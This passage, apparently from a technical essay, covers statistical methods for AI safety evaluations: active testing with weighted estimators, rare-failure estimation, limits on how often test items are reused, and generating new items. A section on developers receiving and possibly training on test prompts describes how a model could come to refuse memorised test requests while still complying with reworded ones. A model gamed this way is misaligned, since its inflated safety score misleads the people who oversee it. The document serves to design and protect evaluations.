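*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used reweighting in a study of security vulnerabilities in 31,132 "skills", packages of instructions and scripts for AI agents. Only 11.5 percent of the skills included scripts, but the researchers made such skills 40 percent of their sample to have enough code to study. The raw vulnerability rate was 38.7 percent. Weighting by the presence of scripts and by the website each skill came from reduced it to 27.3 percent, close to the 26.1 percent that an automated scan found in the whole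 collection.

### A weight for every pick

Active testing extends this idea to samples that change as the answers come in. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) developed it in *Active Testing* for cases where test inputs are plentiful but correct labels are expensive. A second model, the surrogate, predicts how badly the model under test will do on each remaining input. The method draws an input at random, favoring those with a higher predicted loss, and obtains its label. It can then update the surrogate and draw again.

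On three image-classification tasks, this took between a quarter and a half as many labels as random sampling for the same precision. The unweighted average of the chosen inputs clearly overstated the models' error, so Kossen and colleagues used a correction called the levelled unbiased risk estimator (LURE). It comes from Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*. For a failure rate, it is

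estimated rate = (1/M) × Σ vₘLₘ

vₘ = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1)qₘ) − 1]

- N is the number of prompts in the pool, and M is the number tested.
- m is a prompt's position in the test, from 1 to M.
- Lₘ is 1 if the model failed that prompt and 0 if it passed.
- qₘ is the probability with which the program picked that prompt at that step, given everything it had seen so far.

Before pick m, there are N − m + 1 prompts left, so an even draw would give each a probability of 1/(N − m + 1). The first term in the square brackets divides this by the probability the program used for the prompt it picked. If the two are equal, the term is 1 and the weight vₘ is also 1. If the program gave the prompt a higher probability than an even draw would, the term is below 1 and the prompt counts for less.

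The fraction (N − M)/(N − m) scales the correction so that the average weight is 1 at every position in the test. If the program tests the whole pool, the fraction is zero and the estimate is the plain failure rate.

In the example, suppose the program's first pick is equally likely to come from the flagged group or the unflagged group. Each flagged prompt then has a 0.005 probability of being picked first, and each unflagged prompt has a probability of about 0.00056. In a test of 100 prompts, a flagged first pick gets a weight of 0.28 and an unflagged one gets 1.72.

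The correction works because the selection probabilities cancel. At each step, the evaluator knows how many of the tested prompts failed and needs to estimate how many of the remaining ones would. If the program picks a prompt with probability q and divides its result L by q, that prompt contributes q × L/q = L on average. Adding up these average contributions over the remaining prompts gives the number of failures left. Adding the known failures and dividing by the pool size N therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the pool's failure rate at each step. LURE is a weighted average of these estimates, with slightly more weight on the later ones.

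The estimate is most precise when each prompt's probability of being drawn is proportional to its loss. If the 20 prompts the model fails were known in advance and the program drew one of them, each with probability 1/20, a single test would give an estimate of exactly 2 percent. In practice the losses aren't known in advance, so precision depends on how well the surrogate predicts them. Even if the predictions are poor, the estimate is unbiased as long as every remaining prompt has a known probability above zero.

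### Why the usual CAT rule can't be corrected

The usual CAT rule always picks the most informative item, so every other item has zero probability of being picked. The trait can still be estimated because the estimate relies on the items' response curves, but LURE has no such curves and so cannot account for items that had no chance of being picked.

With 100 tests from a pool of 1,000 and qₘ always equal to 1, the weights fall from 0.1 for the first item to about 0.001 for the last. A model that failed all 100 items would get an estimated failure rate of only 5.2 percent. The formula cannot account for items that the program could not have picked.

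Choosing at random from a short list, such as ATLAS's five most informative items, still gives the other items no chance of selection at that step. Farquhar and colleagues show that if some prompts can never be selected, the estimate on average leaves out their failures. A program that drew only from the 100 flagged prompts would estimate a failure rate of 1.5 percent on average, because it would miss the five failures among the other prompts.

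Two suggested repairs give every remaining item some chance of being picked. A softmax rule turns the items' scores into probabilities, so that items with higher scores are more likely to be picked. An epsilon-greedy rule usually picks the item with the highest score, but a fixed share of the time it picks uniformly at random from the whole remaining pool.

Either rule removes the bias, but the estimate may be very noisy. If an epsilon-greedy program explores 10 percent of the time, about 90 of 100 tests use items CAT selects and about ten use items drawn at random. The estimated failure rate depends mostly on those ten draws, and its standard deviation in the example could reach about 4.5 points, more than three times that of an estimate from 100 random prompts. An evaluator who wants a failure rate should therefore choose prompts for that purpose from the start.

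### Results on language models

Kossen and colleagues' surrogates often took a lot of computation to train. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025), Berrada, Kossen and colleagues replaced them with a language model that is given a few labelled examples in its prompt and stays fixed throughout the test. They evaluated versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 70 billion parameters on four text-classification tasks, including hate speech detection.

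In tests with up to 400 labels, the program reduced squared error by a median of 32 percent compared with random sampling, which is equivalent to using about a third fewer labels. A 7-billion-parameter surrogate worked well for a model ten times its size. The program could also choose inputs without first running the model under test on the whole pool, which matters when the model's replies are also expensive.

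These experiments estimated an average logarithmic loss, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily, rather than a failure rate. Classification also has a fixed set of answers, which makes a surrogate's uncertainty easier to measure than it is for free-text answers, where the same meaning can be expressed in many ways.

In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to adapt LURE to written answers, but it did no better than random sampling on any of four benchmarks. Their alternative again uses groups. A smaller surrogate model answers each question ten times, and the program sorts the questions into five groups by how much the answers differ in meaning. It then draws questions at random within each group and weights the results by group size.

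Following a rule from the statistician Jerzy Neyman, the program gives each group a number of tests proportional to the group's size multiplied by the standard deviation of its results. This rule produces the 35–65 split in the earlier example. The standard deviations are unknown before testing, so the program estimates them from how consistently the surrogate answers. It adds a constant to each estimate so that a group on which the surrogate answers consistently still gets some tests.

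This method cut the squared error by up to 28 percent with 70 labels and needed 15 to 28 percent fewer labels for the same precision. On one benchmark, grouping alone reduced the squared error to 91.4 percent of the error under random sampling, and dividing the tests among the groups by the approximate Neyman rule reduced it to 83.7 percent. Using the true standard deviations would have reduced it to 82.8 percent, so better estimates of them could have lowered the error only slightly with those groups.

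In *Generative Active Testing*, Anantha Ramakrishnan, Saeedi and colleagues (2026) kept LURE but turned multiple-choice questions into true-or-false statements before measuring uncertainty. Their best selection rule lowered the estimation error by about 40 percent across three sets of medical and science questions, though they averaged over only ten runs per set. Another rule, which picked questions by the model's raw uncertainty, produced more than four times the error of random sampling on one set.

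Predictions can also improve the estimate after the program has chosen the prompts. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, obtain a predicted loss Pₘ for every input from a cheap model and replace Lₘ in LURE with

Lₘ − λ(Pₘ − P̄)

where P̄ is the average prediction over the pool and λ sets the strength of the correction. If the weighted sample looks riskier than the pool, the estimate moves down. The correction averages zero over the pool, so it adds no bias when λ is fixed in advance. In tests on tables of data and images, this nearly always beat both LURE and random sampling. On the image tasks, random sampling beat LURE, probably because the surrogate predicted the losses poorly. They did not test language models.

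The results on language models are more modest. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) used automatic judges' scores to decide which replies people should label. Its reference method sorts replies into ten bins by score, samples each bin in proportion to its size, and takes the weighted average of the human labels. Adding the best fixed correction based on the scores reduced the squared error by only another 1 to 5 percent in the main tests, because binning had already achieved most of the reduction the scores could provide.

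They also adapted an active method and tried it on 19 question-answering systems. It beat random selection within its own procedure for 18 of them, but beat the simple binned average for only four. Much of an adaptive method's apparent benefit can therefore come from comparing it with a weak baseline. For a safety evaluation, proportional sampling within score bins is a sensible starting point, and a more complicated method should replace it only after beating it in a trial.

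Such a trial should report the average error as well as the squared error. *Fault-Tolerant Evaluation for Sample-Efficient Model Performance Estimators* (Zhu, Wu and Xu, 2026) describes an experiment on a text classifier with a true accuracy of 69.5 percent. The typical error of an active-testing estimate stayed between 3.4 and 3.6 points as the number of labels rose from 10 to 100. Over the second half of that range, the estimates became consistently too high while their random error shrank, so the combined error hardly changed.

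None of these studies estimated how often a model gives unsafe replies to harmful requests. Such failures may be much rarer than wrong answers on a knowledge test, and weighting works least well when failures are rare.

### Rare failures and large weights

Suppose the surrogate puts the chance of failure near zero for a prompt that the model actually fails, and so gives that prompt a hundredth of the selection probability it would have in an even draw. With 100 tests from the pool of 1,000, the program has only about a one-in-1,000 chance of picking it. If the prompt is picked first, its weight is about 90, and this one failure adds 90 percentage points to the estimated rate, although its true share is a tenth of a point. The average estimate over thousands of runs is right, but almost every run misses the failure, and the occasional run that finds it gives an estimate that is far too high.

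Liu, Liu and colleagues blame such weights for LURE's poor results on written answers, because surrogates were often confident where the model under test was not. Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues saw the same problem when they picked a cluster of questions and then a question within it, because multiplying the two probabilities made some of them tiny. On a set of biomedical questions, the weighted estimate had about three times the error of a plain average of the same answers. The plain average was biased, but its lower variance more than offset the bias.

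The usual protection against large weights is to give every prompt a minimum probability of being chosen, as both Kossen and colleagues and Ashouritaklimi and colleagues do. If half the probability at each step is spread evenly over the prompts, no prompt's weight can exceed 2. The estimate is then never much noisier than one from a random sample half the size, but half of the tests no longer benefit from the surrogate.

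Rare failures also make the reported standard error unreliable. In the even split of the earlier example, the 50 unflagged prompts contain no failure in about three runs out of four. In those runs, the standard formula gives a standard error of about 0.36 points instead of the actual 0.99, because it sets this group's contribution to zero. But 50 passes out of 50 are compatible, at the 95 percent level, with a failure rate of almost 6 percent in that group.

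Intervals can be too narrow even when failures are common. In tests by Liu, Zou and colleagues, the adaptive procedure that had lower errors for 17 of the 19 systems produced 95 percent intervals that contained the true value only 88 to 94 percent of the time. Berrada and colleagues propose estimating the error from a single run by repeatedly resampling its weighted losses. After 100 labels, their intervals contained that error about 94 percent of the time, but the method has no theoretical guarantee because the losses in an adaptive run are not independent.

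Mistakes by the judge cause a further problem, since most of the pool is safe and offers many chances for a false alarm. If the judge catches every failure but wrongly marks 1 percent of safe replies as unsafe, the weighted rate in the example averages 3 percent instead of 2. An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can correct for this:

true rate = (judged rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

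*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines a small set of human labels with many judge labels to make this kind of correction.

Incorrect labels can also make active testing fail. Berrada and colleagues traced poor results on a set of film reviews to a large number of mislabelled inputs. Of the 45 inputs on which the model under test had the highest losses, 75 percent had incorrect labels. The problem disappeared when they removed the 136 inputs with the highest losses. Safety evaluators should have a person check the failures with the largest weights and a random sample of passes, since correcting only the failures would bias the estimated failure rate downward.

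### Failures that appear only in some replies

So far, each prompt has counted as a pass or a fail, but a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests, without any trick to get around their training. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful replies to 1.6 percent of the requests when it always chose the most likely next word. When it sampled 10,000 replies per request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74 percent of the requests.

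A report of a failure rate must therefore state how many replies the model gives to each prompt. With one randomly sampled reply per prompt, LURE estimates the average chance of a harmful reply across the prompt pool. That figure is appropriate for users who ask once, but it understates the risk from someone who can keep asking.

Measuring a tiny probability of failure on a single prompt takes thousands of ordinary samples. Angell and colleagues need fewer because they sample from an altered, less safe version of the model. They weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies to match ordinary sampling, and 500 replies were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

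The weights can again become unstable. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that if the altered model rarely produces some of the original's harmful replies, those replies get extremely large weights and the estimate may collapse. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and periodically shift effort to unfinished replies that seem likely to end in failure. Searching over prompts is harder still. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), importance sampling over prompts often finds no trigger for the rarest events and gives an estimate of zero.

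### The pool and deployment

"Unbiased" here means that the estimate would on average equal the failure rate from testing the entire pool. If the pool is a random sample of real requests, its failure rate is also an unbiased estimate of the rate in real use, as long as the mix of requests doesn't change. Safety pools are seldom random samples of real requests, because their makers usually write or collect prompts to cover different kinds of harm, with little regard for how often each kind occurs.

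In the example, flagged prompts make up 10 percent of the pool. If they made up only 0.1 percent of real requests, and the failure rate within each group stayed the same, the model would fail on 0.57 percent of requests. If they made up half of real requests, perhaps because attackers had found the service, it would fail on 7.8 percent. This equals the raw rate from the even split, so the raw rate would be correct for a deployment with that mix of prompts.

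An evaluator who knows the mix of real requests can therefore use each group's real share in place of its share of the pool. This works only if the prompts in each group fail as often as the real requests they represent, and small differences in wording can make those failure rates differ. Angell and colleagues found that even non-adversarial rewording of a request could change the chance of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. They could still predict average and worst-case harm on unseen requests from estimates on an evaluation set, which is encouraging when the new requests resemble those in the set.

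Weighting can't account for kinds of requests that are missing from the pool. The method also can't turn the results of adaptive red teaming into a failure rate, because nobody knows how likely a red team was to invent a particular probe.

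## Limiting how often an item is used

The usual CAT rule leaves most of an item pool unused and gives a few items to almost every test-taker. Every test starts from the same estimate of θ, usually 0, so everyone gets the same first item. The answer to that item can lead to only two new estimates, so there are at most two possible second items and four possible third items. The rule also selects highly discriminating items often, because an item's information rises with the square of its discrimination.

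In *Bayesian model-averaging stochastic item selection for adaptive testing*, Su, Choe and Chang (2025) simulated adaptive versions of several personality and attitude questionnaires. Across 100 five-question tests from a pool of 120 items, the maximum-information rule selected only eight different items, and with 20-question tests it selected 25. Anyone who learned those items in advance could prepare for almost the whole test.

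### The GRE in 1994

The Graduate Record Examination (GRE) is an admission test for graduate schools. In 1994 its paper version ran four times a year with new questions each time. The Educational Testing Service (ETS) also offered an adaptive computer version, which ran almost every day and reused its questions.

In 1994, the test-preparation company Kaplan had 20 employees each take the computer version of the GRE once and memorize what they could. Together they collected 70 to 80 percent of the questions, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994). Kaplan shared its findings only with the Educational Testing Service (ETS). ETS knew of no compromised results, but it halted the test for the last week of December to introduce procedures so that a smaller share of students would see each question.

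ETS also sued Kaplan for copying its questions, and Kaplan later agreed to pay $150,000 (Viadero, 1998, *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions*). The judge found that some questions had reappeared often enough to make cheating possible, although ETS had argued that adaptive selection prevented people from memorizing questions and passing them on. FairTest, an organization critical of standardized tests, reports in *ETS and Test Cheating* that ETS's president agreed in a deposition that one or two good memorizers could have given a later test-taker a substantial advantage.

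After Kaplan's demonstration, students in China, South Korea and Taiwan posted memorized questions on websites, according to The Dartmouth's *Cheating scandal rocks GRE, ETS* (2002). An unknown number of these students dramatically improved their scores on the verbal section.

### Exposure rate and test overlap

Psychometricians track item overuse with two measures. An item's exposure rate is the share of all tests in which it appears. Test overlap is the average share of items that two test-takers have in common. Chen, Ankenmann and Spray (1999), in *Exploring the Relationship Between Item Exposure Rate and Test Overlap Rate*, worked out how the two are related when all tests have the same length.

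If an item has exposure rate r, two tests picked at random both contain it with a probability of about r². Adding up r² over the pool gives the expected number of shared items, and dividing by the test length gives the overlap:

overlap = Σr² / L = N·S²/L + L/N

N is the number of items in the pool, L is the number of items in each test, and S² is the variance of the exposure rates. The second form follows because every test uses L items, so the exposure rates add up to L and their average is L/N.

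With a pool of 400 items and 20-item tests, the average exposure rate is 5 percent whatever the selection rule. If the tests use all the items equally often, S² is zero and the overlap is also 5 percent, the lowest possible value. If they use only 40 of the items, equally often, those 40 each have an exposure rate of 50 percent and the rest have zero. S² is then 0.0225, and the overlap is 45 + 5 = 50 percent.

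The formula assumes many tests, so it overstates the overlap when there are few. If it gives 30 percent for ten tests, the actual average over all pairs is 22 percent. Chen and colleagues give an exact version, which evaluators should use when they have tested only a few models.

Adding items to the pool does little by itself to reduce overlap between tests. Chen and colleagues reproduce a simulation from a 1998 dissertation in which doubling the pool from 360 to 720 items lowered the overlap between 30-item tests only from 37 to 34 percent. The larger pool halved L/N, the ratio of test length to pool size, but the selection rule still chose mainly the most informative items.

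Capping the exposure rate works better because it also limits the overlap. If no item appears in more than 20 percent of tests, Σr² is at most 0.2 × L, so the overlap is at most 20 percent. A lower cap requires more items across all tests. For 20-item tests, a cap of 20 percent requires at least 100 items, and a cap of 1 percent at least 2,000.

### Four kinds of control

The simplest control picks each item at random from the few most informative ones, for example the top five. This stops everyone at the same trait level from getting the same sequence. But an item that isn't picked for the third question is usually still in the top five for the fourth, so the most informative items still appear in most tests. An older variant picks from the top five items for the first question, the top four for the second, and so on, and always uses the most informative item from the fifth question onwards.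 In the 1998 simulation, this variant lowered the overlap only from 37 to 36 percent.

The Sympson–Hetter method, from 1985, enforces a cap by distinguishing between selecting an item and administering it:

1. The tester simulates many adaptive tests and records how often the program selects each item.
2. Each item that exceeds the cap gets a probability of administration equal to the cap divided by its selection rate. If the program selects an item in 60 percent of sessions and the cap is 20 percent, the probability is one third.
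3. In a real test, the program selects the most informative item and draws a random number to decide whether to administer it. If the draw fails, the program sets the item aside for the rest of that test and tries the next best one.

Setting popular items aside makes the program select others more often, and some of those may then exceed the cap. The tester therefore has to repeat the simulation and adjust the probabilities until the usage rates settle. Han (2018) points out in *Components of the item selection algorithm in computerized adaptive testing* that changing even one item in the pool means doing this again. *Controlling item exposure and test overlap on the fly* describes a version that updates the probabilities during live testing, so it doesn't need the advance simulations.

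An overall cap can still leave an item overexposed among similar models. If 15 percent of models are very cautious, a hard item given to all of them and no others has an overall exposure rate of only 15 percent. Testers can prevent this by setting a separate cap for each range of θ.

Hua-Hua Chang and Zhiliang Ying proposed stratification by discrimination in 1999. The tester sorts the pool by discrimination and divides it into layers. In Han's example, a nine-item test draws on 90 items in three layers of 30. The first three questions come from the least discriminating layer, the next three from the middle layer and the last three from the most discriminating. Within a layer, the program picks the item whose difficulty is closest to the current estimate. This saves the most discriminating items until the estimate is accurate enough to use them well, and it makes the test use items from the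 whole range of discrimination.

Stratification needs a fixed test length, so it doesn't work with tests that stop at a target standard error. Discriminating items also tend to be harder, which can leave the last layer short of easy items. The usual remedy is to group items by difficulty and then divide each group by discrimination. For safety items, the layers would also be unreliable if calibration could not accurately rank the items by discrimination.

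With eligibility limits, the program randomly selects which items the test may use before each session starts, based on how often they have appeared so far. Suppose an item was eligible in 80 percent of past sessions and appeared in 40 percent. It appeared in half the sessions where it was eligible, so making it eligible in 40 percent of future sessions would bring its exposure rate down to a cap of 20 percent. The program can update these figures after every session. A simpler version bars any item whose exposure rate is above the cap until enough other sessions have passed to bring the rate back down.

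The 1998 simulation compared several controls in 30-item tests from a pool of 360, where the lowest possible overlap is 8.3 percent:

| Control | Highest exposure rate | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 37% |
| Random choice among five, then four, and so on | 72% | 36% |
| Sympson–Hetter, target of 10% | 14% | 10% |
| Separate limits for each ability group | 10% | 9% |

The average overlap between tests can be low even when some pairs overlap heavily. Under Sympson–Hetter, one pair in this simulation shared 60 percent of its items.

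### The cost in precision

Exposure control makes a test less precise because it replaces some of the best items with weaker ones, and the loss depends on how much weaker they are. Suppose the best 20 items in a pool each have a discrimination of 2, the next 80 each have 1.5, and the difficulty of every item matches the model's trait level. A 20-item test that always uses the best items has a standard error of 0.22. If each item can appear in at most 20 percent of tests and all 100 are used equally, a typical test contains four of the best items and 16 of the others, and its standard error is 0.28. Restoring the original precision would take at least 31 items.

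Han compared selection rules and exposure controls in simulated 20-item tests from a pool of 400. Choosing items by information alone gave the smallest standard errors, but it never used more than half of the pool. Choosing at random among the best few items lost little precision but lowered the highest exposure rate only slightly. Stratification kept every item's exposure rate below 20 percent without further control. Separate exposure caps for six ability groups had the most serious side effect, sharply raising the standard error for test-takers more than 1.5 units from the average. The pool had few very easy or very hard items, and once those reached their caps, the program had to give these test-takers items of the wrong difficulty.

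That result is a concern for safety evaluations because many current models are near the top of the scale, where hard items are scarce. A strict cap on item use there would make the test use more items that every cautious model passes.

Some controls also use much more of the pool than others. *A Comparison of Exposure Control Procedures in CATs Using the 3PL Model* tested a procedure that combines a cap with random selection. That procedure administered almost all the items in a large pool, while Sympson–Hetter, random choice among the best items and no control each administered about 52 percent or less. The combined procedure also produced the least overlap of the four.

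### Newer methods that draw every item at random

Two recent methods choose each item by a weighted random draw from all the remaining items. For each item, Su and colleagues calculate the expected entropy of the estimate of θ after the answer, which measures its uncertainty, and make the item's chance of selection proportional to exp(−entropy). With five-question tests, their method used every item in pools of 22, 40 and 50 across 100 simulated sessions. In ten-question tests from the pool of 50, the average error was 0.95 for both this method and the maximum-information rule. The divergence from the estimate based on all the items was 2.22 for this method and 2.19 for the maximum-information rule.

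Large safety pools would probably not give equally good results. When the estimate's uncertainty is roughly bell-shaped, the selection weight exp(−entropy) is proportional to one divided by the standard deviation. An item that cuts the standard deviation from 1 to 0.71 is therefore only 1.4 times as likely to be picked as one that provides no information. If a pool of 1,000 items has 20 such good items and the rest are useless, the chance that the first pick is a good one is 2.8 percent, compared with 2 percent for a purely random pick. Su and colleagues' main pools had at most 120 items.

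Sharpnack, Tsigler and colleagues (2026), in *S2A3*, describe a more adjustable method for the Duolingo English Test. An item's chance of selection is proportional to

w × (expected information)^β

The weight w works like a Sympson–Hetter probability and makes overused items less likely to be selected. The exponent β controls how strongly selection favours informative items. At β = 0, information has no effect. At β = 1, an item with half the information of another is half as likely to be selected, and at β = 4 it is one-sixteenth as likely. A very large β restores the usual rule of selecting the most informative item.

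In 100,000 simulated sessions with a target cap of 1 percent, the highest exposure rates were 1.1 to 1.2 percent. The estimates correlated with true ability at 0.83 to 0.90, depending on the type of question and the scoring. These results show that a short test can produce useful scores under a very strict cap. They don't show how much the cap reduced accuracy, because Sharpnack and colleagues used the same exposure control in both versions they compared.

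### When a developer receives the prompts

Language models raise a different security problem from human test-takers. Kaplan needed 20 people because each could remember only part of a test. A developer that runs its model on its own servers receives every prompt word for word, and may log it and later train on it. Using an item once can therefore spoil it for all of that developer's future models.

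Harmful requests are easier to prepare for than exam questions. Someone who memorizes a mathematics problem still has to find the answer, but the safe reply to most harmful requests is a refusal, so knowing the request is enough to prepare for it. A developer could also train a model on the test by accident, by using logged conversations that contain test requests. The model might then refuse those exact requests but comply with reworded versions, and its score would overstate its safety.

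Exposure control helps with this problem only for a while. Suppose a developer keeps every prompt from a series of 20-item tests, and the pool has 400 items. If the tests use the whole pool evenly, the developer will have about 23 percent of it after five tests, 40 percent after ten and 90 percent after 45. If they use only 40 items, the developer will have 97 percent of those after five tests but will never see the other 360. Spreading use evenly therefore protects the next few tests but gradually reveals the whole pool.

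For models, evaluators should record which developers have received each item, as well as the share of tests that included it. They can avoid some exposures by running open-weight models on their own machines. For other models, they would need the developer to agree not to keep the prompts, and some way to check that it doesn't.

*Raising the Bar* (Jiang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) offers indirect evidence that published safety prompts become less useful. Successive versions of OpenAI's GPT models gave fewer and fewer toxic replies on RealToxicityPrompts, a public benchmark from 2020, while newer datasets elicited much more harmful behaviour. Leakage would explain this pattern, but the benchmark could also have become too easy. Some of the newer datasets have harder prompts because they use jailbreak templates. Telling the two explanations apart would require new prompts of the same kind and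 difficulty as the old ones.

Most of the pools in the adaptive studies are public, so capping exposure rates can't keep developers from reading the items. Some developers can also work out which items a test would choose. In the web post *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues announce that they have added adaptive testing to HELM, Stanford's evaluation framework, and published the item difficulties for 22 datasets. Li and colleagues have released the calibrated pools for ATLAS. Openness lets other researchers check the work, but it also lets a developer simulate the test and train on the items its model would probably get.

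Keeping the pool hidden prevents this kind of preparation, but each test still exposes some items to the developers' servers. Evaluators can slow this exposure by dividing the pool into several parts, using one part at a time and retiring it after a limited period. They can publish the retired items for others to examine. ETS did something similar after 1994, when it began to use many separate item pools.

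Rotation also lets an evaluator check for leaks by giving a model some items that its developer has received before and some comparable items that the developer has never seen. If the model does much better on the old items, they have probably leaked. The check needs a fair number of items, because even with 100 of each kind and a pass rate of around 80 percent, only a gap of at least about 11 points would stand out clearly.

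Fixed short tests save nearly as many questions as adaptive tests, but they are the most vulnerable to leaks. Every item appears in every session, an exposure rate of 100 percent, so a developer has the entire test after one session.

### How evenly ATLAS used its pools

ATLAS chooses at random among the five most informative items. Li and colleagues report overlaps of 11 to 24 percent on five capability benchmarks and average exposure rates below 12 percent, which they take to mean that the pools are broadly used. The overlap figures are more useful when compared with the lowest possible value, L/N. The last column below gives the size of an evenly used pool that would have the same overlap, calculated as the average test length divided by the overlap. The figures are for ATLAS's strictest stopping rule.

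| Benchmark | Items in pool | Average test length | Lowest possible overlap | Reported overlap | Evenly used pool with the same overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 5,600 | 41 | 0.7% | 11.3% | 364 |
| GSM8K | 1,307 | 70 | 5.4% | 21.3% | 329 |
| WinoGrande | 1,046 | 70 | 6.7% | 18.2% | 384 |
| ARC | 842 | 89 | 10.6% | 19.2% | 465 |
| TruthfulQA | 628 | 48 | 7.6% | 17.3% | 277 |

HellaSwag has the lowest overlap, but also by far the largest item pool. Its tests overlapped about as much as if they had drawn evenly from 364 items and never used the other 5,236.

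Average exposure is the wrong measure of how well a control works, because over a whole pool it always equals test length divided by pool size (L/N), even if every model gets the same test. The published averages are higher than L/N. With the loosest stopping rule, HellaSwag tests used 30 items on average, so the average exposure rate should be 0.5 percent, but the reported figure is 4.8 percent. The reported average probably covers only items that appeared in at least one test. If so, the tests used about 620 of the 5,600 items.

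Li and colleagues don't report the highest exposure rate, which evaluators need to know. In their published algorithm, each test starts with the item whose difficulty is closest to 0, and the random choice begins with the second item. Every model therefore gets the same first item, which has an exposure rate of 100 percent.

### Generating replacement items

If each exposure can spoil an item, evaluators need a steady supply of new ones. The usual way to calibrate them requires collecting answers from many models each time. In the paper behind their web post, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this with a method they call amortized calibration.

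Truong and colleagues predict the difficulty of a new question from its text alone. A language model converts the question into a list of 4,096 numbers that represent its content, and a linear formula turns those numbers into a predicted difficulty. The researchers fitted the formula to the answers of 172 models on 22 datasets, choosing the weights that made those answers most probable. The formula predicted models' answers about as well as a separate difficulty estimate for every question did.

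They also trained a version of Llama 3.1 to write questions of a requested difficulty, rewarding it more the closer the formula's predicted difficulty came to the target. In use, the generator writes 64 candidates and the program keeps the one with predicted difficulty closest to the target. The remaining gap between predicted and target difficulty averaged 0.15 units on test inputs, but this doesn't measure how hard the questions are for real models. Training against a formula can also favour wording that the formula misjudges.

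Truong and colleagues tested two sets of 1,000 generated questions, written in the style of AIR-Bench, on 35 models. For the eight models held out of the calibration, θs from the generated questions correlated at about 0.81 with θs from the original ones. With only eight models, the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.25 to 0.96. The question difficulties came from the answers of the other 27 models, so the result is stronger evidence for the generated questions than for the predicted difficulties.

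The formula predicts only difficulty, because Truong and colleagues assume that all items discriminate equally well. They found no benefit from estimating a separate discrimination for each item, probably because they had too few models. However, estimated discriminations varied tenfold on the safety benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues studied, so a new item of the right difficulty might still discriminate so poorly that it is nearly useless.

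Jiang and colleagues' system, GETA, writes new items during the test. They trained its generator and response model together on 15,000 existing items about bias, ethics and toxicity, then tested eight language models in ten rounds. In each round, the generator wrote 100 items near the current estimate for each model, and all eight models answered them. GETA estimated each item's actual difficulty and discrimination from those answers. It then used the ten items closest to the target to update the model's score, and retrained the generator on items far from the target.

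This avoids relying on predicted difficulties, but it requires many evaluations. A model's final score is based on about 150 items, whereas ten rounds for eight models with the published settings produce 8,000 candidate items and 64,000 model-item pairs. Each item's parameters are also estimated from only eight models, far fewer than in any of the safety calibrations that use fixed pools.

Generating items contributed little to GETA's accuracy. Jiang and colleagues compared its scores with safety leaderboards and with two sets of unseen items, and combined the correlations into an overall validity score. The full system scored 0.875, and a version that drew on a fixed pool scored 0.859. Replacing the statistical method for estimating difficulty and θ lowered the score much more, to 0.488. On unseen items from different sources, the fixed pool did slightly better than the generator (0.834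 against 0.793). The main argument for generating items is therefore security. None of the new items closely resembled an old one, so having trained on the old items should help a model less.

### Before a generated item enters the scale

A person should first check that the item tests the intended trait and has a defensible safe answer. One of GETA's published items describes a boy who stays home from a dance after his mother leaves, and asks which virtue or vice this shows. GPT-3.5 replied "introversion", and GETA raised its estimate of the model's ethics, although the answer has no obvious connection to safety. The judge also needs checking, because a scoring rule that works on the original prompts may fail on new ones.

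The evaluator then needs to collect answers to the new item from real models with a wide range of θs, and analyse them together with answers to established items. Safer models must pass the new item more often. The evaluator also uses the answers to estimate the item's difficulty, but the estimate is not very precise. If the discrimination is 1, the standard error of the difficulty is at least 0.38 with 27 models, even if the evaluator knows every model's θ exactly.

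Items from one generator may also be too similar. If ten new items are variations on one request, a model that refuses the first will probably refuse them all, and a program that treats the answers as independent will overstate its precision. Li and colleagues found signs of such dependence in 0.2 to 2.1 percent of item pairs on ordinary benchmarks, and suggest that shared templates or topics cause it. An evaluator can run the same check on generated items and keep one from each cluster. Finally, each item must be equally hard for models with the same θ from different families, including the family of the model that wrote it.

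Sharpnack and colleagues offer a way to use new items before their parameters are certain. Their scoring averages over an item's plausible response curves, which produces a flatter curve and gives the answer less influence. For example, if an item has a discrimination of 2 but its difficulty is uncertain by one unit, its average curve has a discrimination of about 1.25, and the answer carries roughly 40 percent of the information it would if the difficulty were known. As more answers arrive, the uncertainty shrinks and the item gains influence.

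Duolingo has many test-takers to provide the further answers needed to calibrate new items, but safety evaluators have far fewer models. Each time a model on a developer's server answers a new item, the item is also exposed before it is ready for use. Evaluators could keep items secret by calibrating them on open-weight models they run themselves, but the resulting parameters may not hold for the closed models they most want to test.

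## Whether scores compare when models answer different items

Evaluators often need to compare models that have never answered the same question. Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* that 59 percent of model pairs in a public datastore of results for 165 models had no benchmark in common. An adaptive test creates the same problem within a single item pool, because a cautious model and a reckless one soon get different items. Under strict exposure control, they may share none.

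Their θs are still comparable if three conditions hold:

- The item parameters are correct.
- All the items measure one trait, or every test measures the same mix of traits.
- An item is equally hard for any two models with the same θ, whatever family or language they come from. Psychometricians call this measurement invariance.

Item parameters can be right on average across models without being invariant. If an item has a difficulty of −0.5 for half the models and 0.5 for the other half, a single curve fitted to all of them will have a difficulty of about 0, which is wrong for every model. With a discrimination of 1, two models with a θ of 0, one from each half, would pass the item 62 and 38 percent of the time, but the fitted curve would predict 50 percent for both.

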